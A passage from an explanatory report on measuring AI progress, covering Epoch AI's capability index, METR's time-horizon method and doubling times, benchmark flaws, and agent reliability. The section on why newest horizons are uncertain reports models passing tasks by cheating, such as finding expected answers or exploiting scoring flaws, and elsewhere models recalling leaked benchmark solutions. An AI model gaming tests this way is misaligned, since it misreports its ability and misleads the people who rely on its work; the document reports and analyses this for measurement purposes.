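Epoch AI points out that only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, and the index has no maximum. In principle, a gain from 140 to 150 is as impressive as one from 100 to 110, but it may not add as much to a model's usefulness. The index also leaves out price and speed. When Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on the Artificial Analysis index, Astra cost an average of $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

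Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI re-estimates every model whenever it adds results. In its table covering models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. By September 2026, their order had reversed, with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 and GPT-5.2 at 153.3. In November, Epoch AI moved the whole index to a Bayesian model to get better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to its *Our latest work*.

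Converting points into task length makes them easier to interpret. The rule of thumb is that five points match one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch AI describes this as roughly true when it launched the index, and the work by Ho and colleagues shows where such a rule comes from. They took the models that METR had tested, used about 60% of them to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the 50% horizon, and checked the line on the rest. The result was:

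horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The horizon doubles when C rises by 0.69 / 3.69, or about 0.19 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one doubling takes about 4.5 ECI points, which is close to the rule's figure. The rule should hold about equally well for the 80% horizon, because Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success.

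At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months if a doubling corresponds to five points, or every 3.8 months if it corresponds to 4.5. Over two years, the horizon would grow 49-fold at the first rate and 77-fold at the second.

The fit accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons, compared with 62% for a typical single benchmark. SWE-bench Verified scores predicted horizons less accurately than using the average horizon for every model. Converting one model's score to a horizon is still imprecise. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and by the five-point rule the horizon at the top of that range is about 2.4 times the horizon at the bottom.

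Nobody can properly check the rule on today's frontier models, because METR considers its measurements unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours. The rule gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. Astra scores 16 points higher, so the rule would give it a horizon of about 28 hours.

### How little the public data overlap

Forecasters who want to relate compute to task length need models for which both are known. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found seven such models among 62 prominent systems, using public evidence up to 12 August 2026.

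Compute estimates and METR horizons mostly cover systems from different kinds of company. All 35 open-weight systems in the audit (those whose parameters anyone can download) had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon but only 8 had a compute estimate, and none of those released in 2026 had a compute estimate. A forecaster could fill the gaps by assuming that models with missing data resemble the others, but there is little reason to believe this because companies choose what to disclose.

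One organisation, METR, produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit through its horizon programme. If its tasks are unrepresentative, collecting more results on the same tasks will not reveal the problem.

Switching tests can change a trend's slope as well as its level. Costa then compared the seven models that had horizons on both the original and the January 2026 version of METR's test. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If that ratio applied throughout, a seven-month doubling time on the old test would become 5.8 months on the new one without any change in the models.

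The choice of scale can have a similar effect. Six models had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. On the logistic scale that Ho and colleagues use, the gaps between models were about the same size on both tests (a ratio of 0.98). In raw percentages, the gaps were 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro.

These comparisons are small and come from a single-author preprint, and the 62 systems are a selection rather than a complete set. The 1.2 in particular could easily be 1.05. Costa calculates that METR would need to run about 31 models on both versions to detect a 10% difference reliably. The underlying advice to plan those shared models before changing a test seems sound.

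### When scores move and ability does not

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

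These defects push scores in opposite directions. Faulty tests might take up to 16 points from a model that solves every problem correctly. A model that has memorised the original solutions can still pass those tests, because the project's developers wrote them to fit those solutions. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better recall more than better programming.

Leaked problems distort a trend more than faulty ones do. The faults don't change from year to year, so they mostly lower scores once models get close to the ceiling. Leaks tend to spread as a benchmark ages and people discuss it online, so later models gain more from them than earlier ones did, and the trend looks steeper than it should.

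Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, even though Epoch AI rated it as flawed in September 2026. FrontierMath now has four entries, with the old and corrected sets listed separately. Listing them separately is sensible because each version gets its own difficulty and slope, but Ho and colleagues warn that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones in effect doubles its weight.

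Index publishers can partly guard against leakage and selective reporting. Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% over the September revisions. Epoch AI runs many tests itself so that it doesn't have to rely on the results developers choose to publish. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If so, the real gap between open and closed models is wider than the index shows.

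The harness is harder to deal with, because its effect is sometimes a real gain. With a slope of 1, Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 (62.7% and 99.9%) would put it 0.5 and 6.9 units above the benchmark's difficulty, which is a wider gap than the one between models A and B. Most of a discrepancy like that on one benchmark would not show up in the ECI, because a model's score also depends on its other results. But a harness that helps on many benchmarks at once would raise the model's ECI score.

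Ho and colleagues took much of their data from outside leaderboards and developers' reports, which generally did not test every model in the same harness. If harnesses have improved steadily since 2024, as seems likely, some of the 14 points a year comes from better harnesses. Customers will get that part of the gain only if they use the model in an equally good harness.

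## How is METR's time horizon calculated, and how certain is its doubling time?

A model with a five-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people five hours. This doesn't mean the model can work alone for five hours, and METR points out that models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find that model's time horizon, then fits a line through the horizons of successive frontier models to find the doubling time. The horizons are often uncertain by a factor of two or more in each direction. Most measurement errors affect the doubling time less, but it depends heavily on which years and tasks the fit includes.

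### Tasks, people and runs

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps in a software developer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people one minute to 30 hours. The last seven come from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research problems in machine learning. A typical one-hour task is to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion.

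METR then timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average but no prior knowledge of the task. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of its successful attempts, so successes of one hour and four hours give two hours rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded and so counted towards these times. For 21 tasks with no human timing, researchers estimated the time.

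Each model attempts each task about eight times without human help, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark to match human performance. On RE-Bench, for instance, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Some tasks are variations on one another, so Kwa and colleagues gave each task less weight if it belonged to a large family. A family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

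### From success rates to a horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as:

log-odds of success = α − β × log2(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero when success and failure are equally likely. α describes how well the model does on one-minute tasks, and β describes how fast its success falls each time task length doubles. A fitting program finds the α and β that make the model's actual passes and fails most probable.

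At 50% success the left side is zero, which gives:

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

A model with an α of 5 and a β of 0.6 has a horizon of 2^8.33, or about 322 minutes, close to the 320 minutes METR estimated for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026. α and β also determine the model's expected success rate on tasks of any length.

| Human time | Log-odds | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 3.8 | 98% |
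| 64 minutes | 1.4 | 80% |
| 322 minutes (5.4 hours) | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes (17 hours) | −1 | 27% |

The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve, and for this model it is 64 minutes.

Ho and colleagues use the same S-shaped curve as METR for the scale behind the ECI, but they estimate each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Its results are therefore in hours, which people understand, but the method only works for tasks whose human completion time is known.

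For the second step, METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. Two models illustrate the calculation. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on METR's January 2026 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is a 64-fold increase, or six doublings, in about 560 days, so one doubling took 93 days. METR's fit to all the frontier models since 2024 gave 89 days.

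### Which doubling time to use

METR's original set of tasks, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), is from 2025. In January 2026, METR replaced it with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks, and in November 2026 it added the longer tasks of TH2.

| Tasks | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, original paper | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4× |
| TH1, later update | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6× |
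| TH1 | Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6× |
| TH1 | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| TH1.1, with TH1 for models before 2023 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| TH1.1 and TH2 | Reported in November 2026 | About 3.6 months (110 days) | 10× |

The starting year makes the largest difference to the doubling time. On the TH1.1 tasks, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version has one of 3.6. Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out those eight months of almost no growth, but it also leaves fewer models to fit. The whole TH1.1 trend has only 11 frontier models, and METR gave no interval for its fits that start in 2024.

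The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. On the original tasks, the same two versions of GPT-4 had horizons of 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, so the horizon did appear to grow in 2023. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose (GPT-5 went from 138 to 214 minutes), so the trend line became steeper. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but found this explained little of the difference. It believes the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

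The change in doubling time from 109 to 89 days is well within the range expected from drawing a new set of tasks, but it raises the implied growth in time horizon from tenfold to 17-fold a year.

There is better evidence that growth has sped up at all. In the original paper, OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and fits to data since 2024 show faster growth than fits to longer periods on both sets of tasks. The exact shape of the growth is harder to determine, and one statistical reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that several paths fit METR's data about equally well.

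METR needed TH2 because the older tasks had become too easy for newer models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours on the TH1.1 tasks, and METR does not trust its measurements beyond that length.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks are estimated to be far longer and that some are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which falls between the TH1.1 figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. It is probably the best of the measured rates for forecasting from today's models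 because it covers the newest models and the longest tasks. The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the longest tasks are also the most expensive to time people on.

### Why the newest horizons are so uncertain

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually passes and tasks that it usually fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its limit was. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

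METR calculates these intervals by drawing many random samples from its tasks and model runs and recalculating the horizon for each sample. The width of the interval shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the set. Adding longer tasks narrows the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the original tasks to 2.3 times on TH1.1, but the TH1.1 interval still ran from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

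Mistakes in the analysis also have larger effects on the longest horizons. Until March 2026, METR's fitting program included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR (2026) found that correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and tended to raise those of weak models. The January figures in the table above predate the correction. If the horizon has doubled six times since GPT-4o, lowering the latest value by 20% lengthens the doubling time by about 6%, so the mistake affected the trend much less than the newest estimates.

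The S-shaped curve can also distort a horizon. On the curve, a strong model almost never fails a very short task, but real models sometimes do. Fitting the curve to these failures makes the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks.

METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data, some with curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Of these, a simpler version of METR's own formula, in which all models share one value of β, best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

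All these differences are small compared with the effect of cheating. A model can pass a task without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR removed or changed some tasks for TH1.1 because they were easy to cheat on. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimated horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

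A factor of about 25 is more than four and a half doublings, or nearly 17 months of progress at the November rate. The upper figure is also an extrapolation far beyond the evidence, since no TH1.1 task is longer than 30 hours. If most attempts on the longest tasks count as passes, the data barely show where success starts to fall, and the 50% point is simply where the formula's shallow curve reaches 50%.

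Counting a cheating run as a failure is the better choice for anyone who wants to use the model's work, because a program that passes its tests only by cheating is useless to them. But this may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task without cheating. Using the upper figure for one model and the lower figure for the next could badly distort the trend.

### Whether every doubling is equally hard

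METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on the 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log2(t))

The function f is the same for all models. It never falls, but it can rise faster in some ranges than in others. In the more detailed of the two versions, each task also has its own difficulty, so one task can be harder than another of the same length.

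They found that difficulty was nearly flat for task lengths between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Their versions predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's formula with a shared β. The shared-β formula had done better than METR's usual formula on 11 of 12 measures of prediction.

A tenfold increase in horizon therefore takes much less improvement from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o's horizon of about 5 minutes was in that easier range, so the trend since 2024 begins with some of the easiest doublings. If later doublings have each taken more improvement, models may have gained ability faster than the steady doubling of their horizons suggests.

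Nguyen and Fithian dispute what the exponential growth in horizons means, not that it has occurred. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, the way a degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature.

### How reliable the human times are

The human completion times are the weakest part of the data. In TH1.1, experts estimated the times for 29% of tasks because METR had no usable human timing, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that, for the tasks it did time, METR relied on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers.

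METR agrees that top engineers would be faster than the people it timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that experts in the particular field would be up to 10 times as fast as the people METR timed.

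A time horizon therefore compares a model with a capable newcomer. That comparison could be useful to a company that has just hired a contractor, but it would mislead a manager whose staff have worked on the same code for years.

Other factors affect the task times in different directions. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let people use AI assistance on the RE-Bench tasks, which probably shortened their times and therefore the models' horizons. Random errors tend to make the longest recorded times too long, because if several tasks really take eight hours, the ones with the highest recorded times are likely to be those that METR overestimated. METR calculated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four.

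*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how such errors affect the results by treating each human time as uncertain and including the failed attempts. In every version of the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, or about three weeks for a seven-month doubling time. The horizons changed much more, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. This is an unreviewed blog post by a pseudonymous author who says AI wrote nearly all the code, but the code is public and the result agrees with METR's own checks.

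| Change to the human times | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Use the ordinary average of successful attempts | Average task times rise by about 25% | METR |
| Include failed attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |
| Cap every task at 8 hours | Recent horizons fall by 10–15% | METR |
| Correct for random errors | Frontier horizons fall by about 30% (possibly 0–60%) | METR |
| Use maintainers instead of contractors | Task times fall by a factor of 5 to 18 | Kwa and colleagues |

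The doubling time barely changes because an error of the same factor on every task does not change the slope. The doubling time changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks.

Kwa and colleagues may have run into this kind of error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues suggest that these times may underestimate how long a contractor would need, especially on the easier problems. That would understate the weaker models' horizons and so overstate the growth rate.

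METR could also be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, as METR researcher Tom Cunningham has pointed out. Suppose the newest horizon is twice as long as it should be. Correcting it would remove one doubling. There were about 13 doublings between GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the doubling time over that period would rise by only about 8%. There were six since GPT-4o, so the doubling time since then would rise by 20%, from 93 days to 112.

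ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may instead have underestimated growth. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and true growth is faster than METR's figure. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

### How much depends on the choice of tasks

*How to game the METR plot* makes a narrower criticism of the 2025 measurements. The leading models that year had horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics were public, so an AI company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. A commenter on the post replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier data and on similar trends in other datasets.

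METR later checked for this problem by leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of TH1.1. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of that drop came from removing four RE-Bench tasks, which Opus 4.5 passed 0 to 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 passed at least 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems to be good at this type of problem in general. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

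So the commenter's defence holds for the long trend but not for claims about the latest model. If four tasks can move a horizon by 40%, a model 20% ahead of its rival on METR's chart may not be better.

METR also tends to build tasks that models cannot do yet but might do within a year or two, and it acknowledges that this could bias the selection. A program must be able to score every task, and companies can train models on exactly that kind of task. To avoid overestimating ability, METR would need to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' training exercises, which it says is hard. Witkin considers the tasks so contrived that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That is a reasonable warning about what a horizon means for employment, but it does not explain the steady improvement on the same tasks.

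In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that METR's chart covers only software. He doubts that a model with a 16-hour software horizon could watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. He also refers to problems that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had found with the measure a year earlier. METR agrees with both main points. It warns against handing over every task shorter than a model's 50% horizon, and it found much shorter horizons for visual computer use, which supports the second point.

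METR attributes that gap partly to poor perception. The gap for physical work is also large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on software tasks in TH1, but only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. A single horizon for AI in general would have to average over all these kinds of work, so it would depend mostly on how many tasks of each kind it included.

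The method may not apply to some kinds of work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance software jobs with known prices, and a higher price should usually mean more hours of work. But OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, and METR's researcher says he still doesn't know why. If longer jobs are no harder for models, β is close to zero, and dividing by it gives a meaningless horizon.

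## How long are the tasks that AI can complete reliably?

A company that gives a batch of four-hour tasks to a model with a four-hour time horizon should expect about half of the results to be wrong. That can be good enough if wrong results are quick to find. Suppose an employee would need four hours to do each task herself and can check the model's attempt in 20 minutes. If she redoes the failures, she spends an average of 2 hours 20 minutes per task. If checking takes two hours, she saves no time. Leaving aside the price of the model, delegation saves time when checking takes less than the success rate multiplied by the time the person would need to do the task.

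This rule assumes that the check finds every mistake and that a failed attempt does no damage. METR notes that tasks that are hard to check and damaging to get wrong may need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating. The horizon at that success rate is much shorter than the 50% horizon.

### From 50% to 99%

How much shorter depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest answer. In his half-life model, an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. An AI that completes half of all four-hour tasks would complete a quarter of eight-hour tasks, because it would have to succeed at two four-hour stretches in a row. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at a success rate of p is:

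horizon at p = h × log2(1/p)

Ord's explanation is that long tasks consist of many steps, and an AI that fails at any step usually fails the whole task.

METR's logistic curve gives a different formula, where β is again the fall in log-odds each time task length doubles:

horizon at p = h × 2^(−ln(p/(1 − p))/β)

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* interprets this curve by comparing a task's length to a chess rating. A model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty, just as a chess player's chance of winning depends on the gap between the two players' ratings.

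Hamilton (2026) tried a third curve, the Weibull, which engineers use to study how machines fail. It extends the half-life model by letting the chance of failure per minute rise or fall during a task. A shape parameter of 1 gives a constant chance, and a lower value gives a falling one. For a model with a four-hour 50% horizon, the three curves give:

| Success rate | Half-life | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
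|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% | 77 minutes | 48 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 19 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 12 seconds |

The half-life model fits METR's data worst. Hamilton's estimate of the shape parameter was below 1 for every AI, which persuaded Ord to abandon the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well. Hamilton found that each was better for seven models, and that the two were nearly identical between 20% and 80% success.

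Ord estimates that the time horizon for 99% success is a twentieth as long under the Weibull model as under the logistic, an even wider gap than in the table. He slightly prefers the Weibull but concludes that nobody knows which is right.

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, but TH1.1 has only 228 tasks in total. Almost none of the required tasks could be faulty. If the scoring rejected correct solutions on 2% of tasks, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

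A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern as the Weibull fits even if the AI's chance of failure stayed constant throughout each task. The fits therefore aren't enough to show that an AI becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. If half of all tasks had a half-life of one hour and the other half had a half-life of 16 hours, the AI would complete 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. A single half-life that gave 45% at four hours would give only 20% at eight. Success falls more slowly with the mixture because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

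Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a curve of success against task length cannot distinguish these explanations. Zhao also examined repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's original data, the runs suggested that it rises. This last result is tentative because it comes from a single-author preprint and depends on assumptions that cannot be checked against METR's data.

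### Measured 80% horizons

An 80% horizon is more practical to measure. Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon and doubled at nearly the same rate. The gap is wider for some later models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

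Between those two models, the 50% horizon grew about 12-fold, which implies a doubling time of about three months. The 80% horizon grew between four- and fivefold, which implies a doubling time of a little over five months. If the difference is real, the length of tasks that AI can complete reliably is growing much more slowly than METR's main chart suggests.

At least part of the difference arises because METR reads both horizons from a single fitted curve. Better results on very long tasks can make that curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon. Failures on very easy tasks also lower it. In METR's check that counted Opus 4.6's short tasks as passed, the model's 50% horizon fell to nine hours, but its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The 50% horizon was then a little over four times the 80% horizon, about the same ratio as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

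METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also reports that reasonable alternative curves raise recent 80% horizons by up to 100%. The version that best predicted held-out tasks uses one slope for all models, so its 50% and 80% horizons must grow at the same rate. Its accuracy suggests that the true gap between the two horizons has not widened much. But models did fail on easy tasks, and anyone who needs 99% reliability has to account for those failures.

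If the horizons grow at the same rate, the higher-reliability ones reach any given task length a fixed time after the 50% horizon. At METR's November 2026 rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon is about eight months behind the 50% horizon on the logistic curve. The 99% horizon is 22 months behind on the half-life curve, 28 on the logistic and 37 on the Weibull. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but nobody has measured one at 99%.

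A larger dispute concerns the level of the 80% horizon. Moss (2026) argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's figures were about ten times too long for a randomly chosen task. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and when a model does well on average, the hard ones lower its success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Moss estimated a horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42, for a model that METR's Thomas Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5.

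Kwa and his colleague Alex Barry replied that METR's curve already reflects this variation, because METR fits it to every attempt on both easy and hard tasks. Barry's own analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that Moss's estimate is low because it includes tasks for which METR only guessed the human time, which makes difficulty look more variable than it is. Moss accepted that he had misdescribed METR's method but maintained that his estimate holds if the human times are accurate. METR's method makes its figure seem more credible to me than Moss's lower estimate or Barry's higher one, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

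### Consistency, wording and severity

An 80% success rate doesn't show whether the same tasks fail every time. If they do, users can learn which tasks to do themselves. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Repeated runs agree more often than they would by chance. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data either all passed or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4. If the runs were independent and the slope were 0.6, the factor would be nearly seven.

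In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability more broadly, using 12 measures grouped under four headings. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, meaning that the models used tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The tasks came from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 tasks involve web browsing and handling files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks without known errors.

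| Quality | Test | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times and compare results, actions and costs | Results vary from run to run, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Reword requests, make tools fail, change data formats | Models cope well with tool failures but often less well with rewording |
| Predictability | Compare the model's stated confidence with its results | Confidence is closer to average accuracy, but often a poor guide to which answers are wrong |
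| Safety | Count broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models break fewer rules, and serious violations are rare |

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three qualities into an overall reliability score. This score rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier.

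The slow improvement is partly a result of how they define consistency. A task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so a task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. If a model improves from no successes to three in five, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. This keeps reliability separate from ability, as they intended, but a model can start completing many more tasks in every run without raising its consistency score. A manager who wants to delegate work would learn more from the share of tasks that a model completes in all five runs.

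An agent should do the same thing whether a customer asks it to "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". Rabanser and colleagues generated five rewordings of each task and found that many models did worse on them, although the newest models handled them modestly better. A benchmark that gives every model the same carefully written instructions does not detect this problem.

A badly formatted answer and a deleted database also count equally as failures in a success rate. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall score so that good average behaviour doesn't hide rare disasters. On τ-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Their results cover only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another AI judged the violations, so the results are better evidence of general patterns than of a particular product's risk.

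### What checking and retrying can recover

If attempts were independent, retrying would quickly make up for a low success rate. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would have an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and a 97% chance in five.

GPT-5's results show why the real gain from retrying is smaller. Suppose it always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves each of the rest half the time. Its success rate would be 50% after one attempt and 62.5% after three, and it would never exceed 67% however many times it retried. A person or a different model might solve the remaining third, or GPT-5 might solve them with clearer instructions.

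Retries also depend on a good check, so they help most on tasks whose results can be verified. If a check misses one in ten bad results and the model has a 50% chance of success, about 9% of the work accepted after a single attempt will be wrong. Retrying makes this worse on tasks that the model can never solve, because each attempt is another chance for a bad result to get through. If the check's mistakes are independent, the check would accept a wrong answer within five attempts 41% of the time.

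Checking an AI's work partway through a task can raise its chance of success more than checking only at the end. Under the half-life model, an AI with a four-hour horizon has an 84% chance of completing each hour of a four-hour task. Suppose someone checks the work every hour and allows one retry of each part. If attempts are independent and the checks are perfect, the AI has a 90% chance of finishing all four parts. Checking only at the end and allowing one retry of the whole task gives a 75% chance. But hourly checks take more of the person's attention, and they only work if the task divides into parts that someone can judge separately.

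Cost also limits retrying, even when checking is free. *Agent economics* points out that, under the half-life model, the cost of each AI success grows exponentially with task length, while the cost of a person grows in proportion to it. With a four-hour horizon, an AI needs an average of four attempts at an eight-hour task and 1,024 at a 40-hour task. If each attempt costs a hundredth of what a person would charge for the task, retrying is cheaper for tasks of up to about 27 hours. Halving the AI's price would extend that limit by only four hours, whereas doubling its horizon would double the limit.

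People could check less of a model's work if the model reported lower confidence on the tasks it got wrong. If a model reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help people choose which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that models had generally become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably better on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse.

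According to Rabanser and colleagues, coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable partly because people review their work. A programmer can reject a bad change before it takes effect, but an unattended AI customer-service agent may send the wrong refund before anyone checks, and trying again could send a second one.

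## How well have past extrapolations predicted later benchmark results?

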